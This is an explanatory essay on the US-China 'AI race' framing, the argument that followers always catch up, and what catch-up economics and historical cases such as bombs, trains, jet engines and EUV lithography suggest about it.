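# Is AI development a race in which the follower always catches up? The US-China race framing and its effect on policy

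## What does it mean to call AI a race, and what is the catch-up argument?

Race framing describes the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between the United States and China that one of them will win. The White House adopted it openly in July 2025 in an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". The plan opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance", a line that *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes and attacks. People who use the framing often add the catch-up argument, which holds that a follower with many engineers and state-directed resources can always match the leader's innovations. Both ideas bear on whether Washington should sell chips to China, how strictly it should regulate its own companies and whether anyone can risk slowing down for safety.

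### How developers build a frontier model

The rivalry centres on large language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of examples to produce text, computer code and other output. A model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model predicts how a stretch of text continues, and a program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of these steps, further training rewards the model for answering questions and completing tasks well.

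According to Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, AI advances depend on compute, algorithms and data, of which compute is the most fundamental. Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. Algorithms are the designs and training recipes, and data is what a model learns from. Developers also need researchers, some of whose knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it by practice and it is hard to write down or copy.

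The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time. The leader is the country or company with the most capable technology, and the follower is the one behind it. The lag is how long the follower takes to match a level of capability the leader has reached, usually measured in months. Wang (2025), a writer on Chinese technology, places China "behind the US, but not by years" in the annual review *2025 letter*.

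Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, shows that a model that follows overall can still lead at a particular skill. Moonshot claimed frontier-level performance but conceded that K3 trailed two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Yet K3 took first place in one public ranking, for coding website interfaces. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early scores might overstate how reliably K3 performs in real work.

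Many companies keep their models on their own servers, so customers see only the answers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Moonshot promised to release K3 as an open-weight model, which lets developers modify it and host it themselves, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026).

A follower can learn from even a closed model through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of using distillation to extract the abilities of its Claude models. Beijing calls such accusations "groundless", according to WTOP News' *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (2026). Catching up is made harder by export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making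 machines or related services abroad.

### From China's 2017 plan to Kimi K3

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an account of how technology companies have used those fears. The main events since then are these:

- 2017: China's State Council publishes a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.
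- September 2018: Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China, publishes the book *AI Superpowers*.
- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering.
- 20 January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model, on Donald Trump's first day back in office.
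- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- 16 July 2026: Moonshot launches Kimi K3.

### The catch-up argument, premise by premise

Few people state the whole catch-up argument at once. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Progress in AI follows one path, so the follower will reach every point that the leader has passed.
2. The follower can observe the leader's results and copy them.
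3. Copying is cheaper than discovering.
4. Engineers and state money can substitute for originality.
5. Therefore every lead is temporary.

Lee came close to asserting all of this in 2018. In *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an IEEE Spectrum interview about the book, Lee said that AI had moved from "an era of discovery", in which whoever makes the discovery has a huge edge, to "an era of implementation". The algorithms were by then "pretty well known", and what mattered was speed, execution, capital and data. Lee gave China the edge in all four. Lee's model of success was the Chinese messaging app WeChat, whose makers kept adding features that users wanted and dropping the ones that failed, until Facebook was copying them. That autumn, Lee told a conference that the global race was over "who can implement faster and better not who can invent better", as quoted in Fortune's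 *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race* (2018).

The release of ChatGPT in San Francisco four years later showed that discovery was not finished. The investment adviser Nina Xiang argued in *Nikkei Asia* in November 2023 that innovation, "especially in AI, is not a linear process", and that ChatGPT had mattered more than the combined output of thousands of Chinese start-ups. Xiang concluded that China was unlikely to challenge American supremacy "for a long time". Li excerpts the article in *Chinese AI is not a threat in some US imagination*.

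That forecast also proved wrong, since R1 appeared fourteen months later. But the remark about linearity holds up rather well, because o1 was the kind of jump Xiang had in mind. DeepSeek still matched it in four months. Arbel and Tokson explain that OpenAI disclosed little about its method, but the release alone showed that the approach worked at scale, and competitors could then work towards a confirmed target. Until then, much of the American lead had depended on chips and capital. On their account, the new approach moved the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate.

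The catch-up argument can hold even if AI development changes direction, as long as the follower can change direction too. It fails when the new direction requires something the follower lacks and cannot copy. Arbel and Tokson name two technologies in which leaders have stayed ahead for decades: stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. Both depend on industrial capacity, enormous investment and tacit manufacturing knowledge. AI research is easier to copy because it leaks through published papers, public access to models and the movement of staff. But AI also needs chips made with extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is a problem for the catch-up argument.

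Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave evidence for both sides of the catch-up argument in a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Liang called the advantages that companies gain by keeping technology closed "temporary" and said OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. Asked whether technology holds any secrets, Liang answered that it does not, "but replication requires time and cost". Nvidia's chips, for example, were easy to replicate in theory, but a new team would need so long to form and to reach the next generation that Nvidia remained well protected. Liang also estimated that China's best developers needed perhaps twice the compute because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice again because they used data less efficiently, for a total of four times the compute for the same result. This was one executive's estimate, from before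 R1, but it shows that a model can be expensive to build even when the ideas behind it are easy to obtain.

People who agree on much else disagree about the premise on engineers and state money. Its supporters can point to the number of Chinese researchers and workers. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, said in 2025 that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* counts about 105 million manufacturing workers in China against 13 million in the United States. The article also repeats the contrast that Wang's 2025 book *Breakneck* is known for, that engineers run China and lawyers run America.

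Wang's own position goes further than the premise. Wang wants to "dissolve" the distinction Western elites draw between innovation, which they reserve for the West, and scaling up, which they concede to China. Wang argues that Chinese workers make technical improvements on the factory floor every day. If Wang is right, a large engineering workforce is itself one source of originality and does not need to substitute for it.

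Liang, who worked in the industry, disagreed with the premise, saying that "more investments do not equal more innovation". Liang thought Chinese companies lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people, not capital. Liang argued that the real gap was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years people spoke of, and that unless this changed China would "always be only a follower".

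Huang Ping, a scholar of innovation in Shenzhen whose September 2025 essay appears in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, accepts much of that diagnosis and is untroubled by it. Huang argues that China is weak at going "from 0 to 1" and strong at going "from 1 to 10", so it should exploit that strength and aim for rough parity. An essay in China Leadership Monitor casts doubt on the strength and directly contradicts Lee's thesis. It finds an "AI implementation gap" in China, and blames regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled practitioners for holding back diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy.

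The four premises leave out chips, which is a serious omission. State money can buy only what someone will sell or what domestic industry can make. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng breaks his silence* describes a leaked talk to investors in which he again named access to compute as the main gap between the US and China.

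Even if all four premises hold, they do not show that the follower ever draws level. Let L(t) be the leader's capability at time t and d the follower's lag in months. A follower that copies everything has capability F(t) = L(t − d), so it matches each advance d months late and stays behind as long as the leader keeps improving. The claim that "every lead is temporary" is therefore true of each advance but not of the leader's overall lead. Copying can shorten the lag only to the time that copying takes, so to overtake the leader, the follower must find something the leader has not.

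The catch-up argument is therefore not enough to support predictions that China will move ahead. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at the Chinese company Tencent, has said that a Chinese company could be the world's leading AI firm within three to five years. Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China’s growing technological ambitions*, which reports the prediction, links China's prospects to growing risk-taking and innovation, neither of which copying requires.

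### Three claims in one word

Calling AI development a race tends to imply that there is one race, that the follower can always match the leader, and that whoever is first wins. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

Calling AI development a single race implies that both countries want the same thing and that one yardstick measures their progress. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes a simple race to a benchmark, an arms race, an innovation race with many winners, and an endless platform race for users. It places American investment mostly in the arms race and the race to benchmarks, and describes China as competing increasingly in innovation and platforms. A commentary on the Chinese business site Caixin, *America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025), also denies that the contest is "a linear chase". The single-race framing has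 adherents in both countries. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, found that China's state news agency celebrated R1 as putting China in front, in the same weeks that Senator Chuck Schumer cited it as America's "Sputnik moment".

The claim that the first to arrive wins comes in a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Sam Roggeveen, in Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, tests this against the atomic bomb. Who got the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War. Roggeveen argues that whether AI development is a race depends on whether AI will eclipse nuclear weapons in importance and whether the United States and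 China are already in an existential struggle. The weak form, which doesn't require a finish line, appears in the Action Plan, which predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits.

The strong form is hard to reconcile with the catch-up argument. If followers always catch up, a lead can bring permanent victory only if the leader does something irreversible before the follower arrives. With a lag like the one between o1 and R1, the leader would have four months to do it. Wang argues that Chinese developers would probably follow closely if America built superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, so America would lose its monopoly, as it did with the bomb, unless the advantage were decisive at once. Someone who believes both claims must explain why a follower that has matched every earlier advance would fail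 to match the last one. One possible explanation is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. This may be right, but it is an exception to the catch-up argument and needs its own evidence.

In public debate, the two claims still support the same demand. In November 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "China is nanoseconds behind America in AI" and called it "vital that America wins by racing ahead". Combs (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington* that he said this after Nvidia failed to win permission to sell its powerful Blackwell chips in China, so he was an interested party. After the launch of Kimi K3, the investor and Trump adviser David Sacks attacked state regulation and proposals for federal approval of new models, and warned that with such rules "we'll watch our lead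 evaporate".

Sacks can be read consistently as saying that leads decay, so a country that wants the benefits of leadership has to keep renewing its lead, much as a company must keep improving a product that rivals imitate. This is the most defensible version of the case for speed, and it gives up the idea of a final victory. Each month ahead then has a limited value, which a government can weigh against the safety lost by hurrying.

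Arbel and Tokson also think the leader's advances leak to its rivals, but they give the opposite advice. They argue that if every release by the leader shows its rivals that a goal is achievable, racing ahead helps the rivals advance too. Lee warned in 2018 that if America held back self-driving trucks to protect drivers' jobs, "the only outcome is that China will catch up". The two positions differ over where a follower's progress comes from. Slowing the leader also slows a follower that relies on the leader's discoveries, but not one that makes its own.

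## Under what conditions does a follower catch up with a leader?

Economists have studied this question since the 1950s, mostly by comparing whole countries as they industrialised. Their work supports the claim that a follower can grow faster than the leader for a while by copying, as long as it already knows enough to copy well. But in the standard models, a follower that depends on copying stops closing the gap before it catches up.

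### The advantages of a late start

The idea that a late start can help goes back to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who studied how continental Europe and Russia industrialised after Britain. A backward country can borrow from a large backlog of techniques invented in richer countries, and it can adopt the newest ones without resistance from people who use the old ones. According to *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages* (Lin, 2016), Gerschenkron also found that the more backward a country was, the more its industry grew in a sudden spurt, the larger its plants were, and the more it relied on special institutions to gather capital for new industries and guide the people running them. Two premises of the catch-up argument, that copying is cheaper than discovering and that state money can help, therefore have a respectable origin in his work.

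The premise that every country follows the same path has less support there. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) criticised Marx's claim that an advanced country shows a less developed one its own future. The claim is half true, since Germany broadly followed England, but a backward country's development may "differ fundamentally" from the leader's precisely because it is backward.

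Few countries have used the advantage. Between 1950 and 2008, only 28 economies in Lin's main comparison narrowed their gap with American income per head by more than ten percentage points. South Korea rose from 9 to 63 percent of the American level and Taiwan from 10 to 67 percent, while over 80 percent of the world's countries remained at half of it or less. Several European countries on the list were still recovering from war in 1950, which makes their gains look more impressive than they were. Japan rose from 20 percent in 1950 to 72 percent in 1980, but had reached only 73 percent by 2008. Income per head is only a rough proxy for technology, but Japan seems to have stopped gaining on the United States before catching up.

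### What a follower needs before it can copy

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, offered an explanation for both the successes and the failures. When a leading country replaces an old machine, it gains only the improvements that have appeared since it bought that machine. A follower's machines were already out of date when it installed them, so replacing one with the best available brings a larger gain. As the follower's equipment approaches the leader's, fewer large gains remain and its growth slows.

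Whether a country can make these jumps depends on what Abramovitz called social capability, which includes education, technical competence, and institutions that can organise and finance large enterprises. A country's potential to catch up is greatest when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". Abramovitz conceded that nobody knew exactly what social capability meant or how to measure it. This is a weakness, because anyone can explain a failure afterwards by saying that the country lacked social capability.

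Abramovitz used data on 16 industrialised countries from 1870 to 1979. The lower a country's productivity at the start, the faster it grew, with a near-perfect rank correlation of −0.97. The followers' productivity levels also became much more alike, but on average they made no net gain on the leader, the United States, in more than a century. As Abramovitz pointed out, the data probably overstate catch-up because all 16 countries had succeeded in industrialising.

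Companies face a similar constraint. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, because people learn by connecting new things with familiar ones. For example, students who had learned the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. A firm's research therefore produces discoveries and also keeps the firm able to understand other people's.

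A firm cannot simply buy this ability, because newly hired scientists need considerable time to learn how the firm works, and much of that knowledge is tacit. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never return to it, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. The firm no longer recognises the signs that the field has become important, and returning is more expensive because it skipped the early learning.

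Copying an advance may be cheaper than discovering it, but only for a firm that has kept paying for its own research. That research builds absorptive capacity, the ability to use what others have discovered. The need for this capacity is also a better reason to care about engineers than the catch-up argument's claim that they can substitute for originality. Whether or not they can, a country needs them to understand and rebuild what others have invented. Chinese AI developers also do original research, and on this account it is part of the reason they can copy quickly.

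### The catch-up equation

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, modeled catch-up mathematically. To explain how education helps an economy grow, they started from the observation that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques sooner. In their simplest model, the technology in use today equals the best that was available w years ago, and education shortens w. This is the delayed copier, F(t) = L(t − d), with a delay that depends on education. They thought a fixed delay was unrealistic, because people have more reason to adopt an improvement when it is more profitable. So they also built a model in which the follower improves faster the further behind it is. In that model, the gap persists as long as the frontier keeps advancing, and it is wider when the frontier advances faster.

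Benhabib and Spiegel (1994), in *The role of human capital in economic development*, treated the leading country as the frontier and gave the follower some innovation of its own, on top of what it gains by copying. The equation is easiest to work with on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiplications of capability. Write x for the gap between leader and follower on this scale, and let:

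- g be the leader's growth rate per year;
- f be the rate at which the follower would grow if it had nobody to copy;
- c be the strength of copying, meaning how much extra growth the follower gets for each unit of gap.

The follower's total growth is f + c·x, so the gap changes at this rate:

dx/dt = g − f − c·x

When the gap is large, copying adds a lot and the gap shrinks. As it shrinks, copying adds less, until the follower is growing exactly as fast as the leader. From then on the gap stays at:

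x* = (g − f) / c

Dividing this by g converts it into a lag in years.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that g = 1, f = 0.4 and c = 1.2 per year; these numbers do not describe any real country. The gap settles at 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, which the leader covers in half a year, so the follower matches every advance six months late and never closes the gap. If g doubles to 2 while f stays the same, the gap settles at 1.6 / 1.2, or about 1.33, and the lag grows to eight months, the time the leader now takes to cover that distance.

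The lag also equals (1 − f/g) / c, so the follower can shorten it by raising c or f. Doubling c to 2.4 would cut the original lag from six months to three, but raising c alone could never eliminate it. With c at its original 1.2, raising f from 0.4 to 0.7 would also cut the lag to three months, and raising f to 1, the leader's rate, would eliminate it. A follower that only copies, with f = 0, would stay ten months behind however fast the leader moves.

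A follower must therefore innovate as fast as the leader to draw level, and faster to overtake. The catch-up argument's premises about copying concern only c, but its conclusion depends on f if it means that the leader loses the lead.

The equation also shows why a shrinking lag is weak evidence that the follower will catch up. Suppose the follower in the example starts two years behind a leader with g = 1. The lag is about eleven months after one year, under eight after two, and six and a half after three. Someone who extended the first year's decline in a straight line would expect the follower to catch up before the end of the second year.

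In Benhabib and Spiegel's model, the country with the highest rate of innovation eventually takes the lead and pulls the others along as a "locomotive". Their simulations suggest that this can take a very long time. They tested the model on the growth of 78 countries between 1965 and 1985. Among the poorest third, the catch-up term was statistically significant but the domestic innovation term was not. Among the richest third, the pattern was closer to the reverse, though the evidence for domestic innovation was weak and each group had only 26 countries. These results are consistent with the idea that a country near the frontier has less left to copy.

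A more recent model has the same long-run outcome. In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) modelled firms that decide how much to invest in adopting techniques from abroad. Every country in the model eventually grows at the frontier's rate, but those held back by poor schooling, scarce credit or technologies that do not suit local conditions do so at a lower level of income.

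Raising f may also require different institutions from raising c. Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that centralised bureaucracies are good at exploiting existing technology, while decentralised systems are better at pioneering. If Frey is right, the same government policy could improve a country's copying and weaken its originality. State money would then help a follower get close to the leader but make it harder to go further.

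### How much does it help to be far behind?

The equation makes the important assumption that each extra unit of gap gives the follower the same extra push. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares several possibilities, including one in which the benefit of copying levels off when the leader is far ahead, perhaps because distant technologies are harder to adopt. The table applies three of these possibilities to the worked example, with f = 0.4 and c = 1.2.

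| How the push from copying responds to the gap | Lag if g = 1 | Lag if g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's | 4.9 months | 5.1 months |
| Rises with the gap on the log scale, as in the equation above | 6 months | 8 months |
| Levels off at c | 8.3 months | Grows without limit |

The last case is the worrying one for a follower, because copying can add at most 1.2 to its growth, which limits its total growth to 1.6 per year. It can keep up with a leader growing at 1, but each year it falls further behind a leader growing at 2. The claim that "every lead is temporary" is then false even for single advances, since each one takes longer to match than the last.

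Benhabib and Spiegel fitted the model to data from 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 and found more support for the version in which copying levels off. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep pace with American productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. They caution that this is not a formal test, and they had estimated the threshold from the same data. In another model, from *Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012), an economy also either keeps pace with the frontier or stagnates in the long run, depending on its policies and starting conditions.

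China is far from that schooling threshold, so the estimate has no bearing on AI. The shape of the curve might still be relevant, because a developer that is short of chips cannot reproduce everything it understands. Beyond some point, a wider gap would give it more to copy but would not help it advance any faster. That would contradict the assumption that a follower can copy whatever it observes.

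### When there is more than one path

In the equation, both countries move along a single line and differ only in how far along it they are. Real technologies can change direction, and a new direction may suit one country better than the other.

A follower can fall further behind when new technology suits the leader's conditions better than its own. From 1870 to 1929 the average productivity gap between the United States and other industrial countries seems to have widened. Abramovitz attributes this partly to the technology of the time, which rewarded large-scale production and heavy use of capital and natural resources. America had a huge, fairly uniform market and plenty of land, forests and minerals, so its rivals could not exploit the same inventions equally well. Recent AI progress has used a great deal of compute, which gives a similar advantage to whichever country has the most advanced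 chips.

A new technology can also favour the follower, which may pass the leader by adopting it first. This is called leapfrogging. Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, modelled how it could happen even if everyone behaves sensibly. The leading country's long experience with the old technology makes it productive and its wages high. The new technology is at first less productive than the old one in experienced hands, so the leader's firms have no reason to switch. The follower has less experience with the old technology and lower wages, so its firms find the new one profitable from the start. They learn by using it, and if it has more room to improve, they eventually pass the leader.

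The model requires that the wage difference is large, that the new technology looks unattractive to experienced producers at first, that experience with the old technology is of little use in the new one, and that the new technology eventually becomes much better. Under these conditions, leads are temporary, as the catch-up argument concludes. But they end because the follower does something the leader has not done, which contradicts the argument's premise that progress follows one path.

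AI seems to meet these conditions only in part. A chip shortage could push Chinese developers towards methods that use less compute, much as low wages push the follower in the economic model towards the new technology. But leading American companies do not seem committed to old methods, since OpenAI released the first "reasoning" model when it was the leader. They can also adopt a compute-saving method themselves and run it on more chips. To overtake them and stay ahead, a follower would need a method for which the leader's existing chips, staff and software were of little use.

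*Technological Regimes, Catching-up and Leapfrogging* (2001), by Keun Lee and Chaisung Lim, distinguishes three kinds of catching up in South Korean industries. Makers of consumer electronics and personal computers followed the leaders' path. Hyundai skipped a stage by going straight to engines with electronic fuel injection without first mastering the carburettor. Mobile phone makers created their own path by commercialising CDMA, a digital standard that the established producers had not yet brought to market.

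Only path-following matches the usual catch-up argument. Stage-skipping supports the premise that copying is cheaper, because the follower avoids paying for steps the leader had to take, but the follower is still pursuing a goal the leader has already reached. Path-creation corresponds to f in the equation. A follower that creates a path has no leader to show that the goal is achievable, so it takes on the risks of discovery that it avoided by copying.

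### Does the follower keep trying?

The catch-up argument also assumes that the follower stays in the race. In patent-race models, where firms spend money on research and only the first to finish wins the prize, the follower may drop out. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole, 1983) examines when a small lead is enough to decide the race.

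Suppose two equally able firms each need ten steps to reach the prize, the leader has already taken one, and each can see what the other is doing. If the follower speeds up, the leader can speed up too and still finish first. The follower can foresee that it would spend its money and win nothing, so it quits. A one-step lead is therefore enough to decide the race, and the leader can continue at a comfortable pace.

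The result changes if the follower can pull ahead before the leader notices, or if one lucky discovery can carry it past. The follower then has a reason to continue. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Christopher Harris and John Vickers, 1987) analyses a race in which effort improves a firm's chances of progress without guaranteeing it. The two firms compete most intensely when they are close. The leader tends to try harder than the follower, so its lead tends to grow, but bad luck can still undo it.

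Josh Lerner's *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997) found that disk drive makers trailing the leader tended to innovate more than the leader did. One explanation is that a leader's better product partly replaces its own sales, while a follower's takes customers from other firms. Followers that are far behind may still give up.

How far this applies to AI depends on what the prize is. A company with the world's third-best model can still sell it, so being behind is a much weaker reason to quit than in a patent race. The models fit better if the first to reach some level of capability gains a decisive strategic advantage, or if a lead helps the leader improve faster. The catch-up equation rules out the second possibility by holding g constant.

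The catch-up argument leaves out state funding. A private firm that expects to lose will stop spending, but a government can keep funding a follower to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. That funding keeps f and c above zero when they would fall under market conditions, but it does not by itself raise f to g.

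## Have engineers and state money closed technology gaps before?

Countries with many engineers and generous state funding have closed some technology gaps within a few years and struggled with others for decades. The difference depends partly on what the follower had to copy, how much of the knowledge was tacit, whether the technology kept advancing, and whether the follower had a large market in which to learn by producing.

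### Gaps that closed

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The CIA had thought 1953 more likely. The bomb closely copied the plutonium design used on Nagasaki, which the Soviets had obtained from Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos. Soviet physicists also had their own design, which proved lighter and more powerful when they tested it in 1951, but Lavrenty Beria, who ran the project for Stalin, wanted to use the American design because it had already worked.

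Besides the stolen design, the Soviet Union needed uranium, a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium. It obtained these at enormous cost, partly with prison labour, and it had excellent physicists who had been working on the problem since 1943. The bomb needed no market because the state was the only customer. The Soviet goal also stayed fixed. American bombs kept improving, but a bomb of the 1945 type could still destroy a city in 1949, so the Soviet Union could end the American monopoly without matching the latest model.

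In 2004 China's Ministry of Railways offered foreign manufacturers large orders for high-speed trains if they shared technology with Chinese partners, and companies including Kawasaki and Alstom agreed. The line from Beijing to Tianjin opened in 2008, 44 years after Japan's first bullet trains, and a train of Chinese design, the Fuxing, entered service in 2017. Foreign engineers trained Chinese staff directly, which is the easiest way to pass on tacit knowledge. The leading countries' technology was also improving slowly, since French trains were already running at 300 kilometres per hour in 1989. China then built more high-speed track than the rest of the world combined, which gave its manufacturers more practice than any of their competitors.

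Bell Labs in the United States demonstrated the modern silicon solar cell in 1954, and Chinese companies entered the business in earnest around 2001. They bought production lines from Western toolmakers, so much of the know-how came with the machines. Some founders had trained abroad. By about 2008 China was the largest producer of cells, and it now has over 80 percent of the world's capacity at each main stage of manufacturing. The early customers were mostly foreign, especially in Germany, where subsidies had created demand. Chinese local governments offered cheap land and credit, but the competition was mostly among private firms, many of which went bankrupt.

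Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991. China subsidised electric cars from 2009 and for several years favoured cars with batteries from approved, mostly Chinese, suppliers. By 2017 the Chinese company CATL was the largest maker of car batteries, and in 2025 BYD sold more fully electric cars than Tesla. Chinese companies had struggled for decades to match foreign petrol engines, and the switch to electric cars made much of their rivals' engine experience irrelevant. This is closer to leapfrogging than to the copying that the catch-up argument describes.

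### Gaps that stayed open

The Soviet Union copied American computers, but American technology kept advancing in the meantime. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to clone IBM's System/360, which had reached customers in 1965, partly to run IBM's software. The first clones appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had already announced the next generation. Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080 processor, released in 1974, in about three years, but needed about seven for the 8086, released in 1978. Each generation of chips required purer materials and finer equipment, which Western governments would not let companies sell to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union also had no mass market for computers, so its factories got less practice than their American competitors.

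Chinese jet engines have taken far longer, although China could buy, license and take apart foreign ones. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, *International Security*, 2019) describes the difficulties. A change of a tenth of a millimetre in the clearance around a rotating part can affect the whole engine. At one point, Chinese engines in a copy of a Russian fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with every 400 for the original. China spent about $22 billion on a home-grown combat engine between 2010 and 2015, yet in 2018 it put Russian engines back into three of the four J-20 stealth fighters it flew at its main air show.

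That gap has since narrowed. In July 2024, *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development* (Narayanan, 2024) still described decades of "relatively limited" achievements. In January 2026, the J-20's manufacturer released pictures of the aircraft flying with what appeared to be the WS-15, the engine originally meant for it, according to *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (Army Recognition, 2026). By December, Chinese media were reporting that the country's main fighters all had domestic engines, according to World Journal's *珠海航展／國產主力軍機全換「中國心」 「天山」發動機首秀*. Those reports come from a publicity campaign before an air show and give no reliability figures.

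China is further behind in airliners. Its C919 still flies on engines from CFM, a joint venture of American and French companies. After CFM's exports were suspended in mid-2025, the C919's manufacturer delivered 15 aircraft that year against an original target of 75, according to the aviation data company ch-aviation. Asia News Network's *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine* reports that a Chinese replacement engine, in development since 2016, is close to certification.

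Stealth aircraft are a more direct test of copying, because so much of the knowledge was available. A Soviet physicist published the theory of how to reduce radar reflections in 1962. American professors have published technical work on it since the 1980s, and Russia and China examined an F-117 stealth aircraft that Serbia shot down in 1999. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), a series in which Gilli and Gilli answer a critic, adds that no other country had yet fielded a stealth bomber like the American B-2, and that China's J-20 was still inferior to the F-22. Two slightly loose fasteners can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar, and a factory cannot learn to work that precisely from theory, wreckage and stolen files.

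Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography may be the hardest case. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of these machines, which chipmakers began using for mass production in 2019. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, which retells a Reuters investigation, reports that a team in Shenzhen that includes former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025, partly from components of older machines bought second-hand. The prototype generated EUV light but had produced no working chips. The official target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Copying ASML's machines also means copying the work of its suppliers, such as the German company Zeiss, which takes months to make and align the mirrors.

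In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up unveiled a separate EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it at three to five years from mass production. ASML had reached about 250 watts before its customers began mass production. China is also only starting to make the older deep ultraviolet machines. A state-owned company planned to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (The Standard, 2026). ASML makes 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

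The starting dates in the table are approximate. The milestones also differ in difficulty, since becoming the largest producer of a technology is harder than building a working version.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Gap | Follower's time from a serious start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 4 years | 4–6 years |
| High-speed rail | Japan, 1964 | China, 2008 | 44 years | 4 years, or 13 to its own design |
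| Solar cells | US, 1954 | China largest producer, about 2008 | 54 years | About 7 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | Japan, 1991 | China's CATL largest maker for cars, 2017 | 26 years | About 8 years from car subsidies |
| IBM-type mainframes | US, 1965 | USSR, early 1970s | About 7 years | About 4 years, but already outdated |
| Stealth fighter | US, 2005 (F-22) | China, 2017 (J-20) | 12 years | About 20 years, still inferior in 2019 |
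| Engine for a stealth fighter | US, 2005 | China, about 2026 | About 20 years | More than 20 years |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands, 2019 | China, 2028–2030 if plans hold | 9–11 years | About 10 years |

The time China took from a serious start is a better measure of what engineers and state money can do than the full gap. The gap makes China's greatest successes look like its slowest, because for most of those 44 or 54 years the country was poor or was not trying. Counted from a serious start, the successes mostly took between four and eight years, while the aircraft and their engines took more than twenty.

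### Why weapons have become harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli have a theory of why engineers and state money failed to close the gap in stealth fighters. They argue that a rising power could copy the leader's weapons cheaply before the First World War, as many scholars of international relations assume it still can, but that this has become steadily less true because weapons have become vastly more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Each part can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

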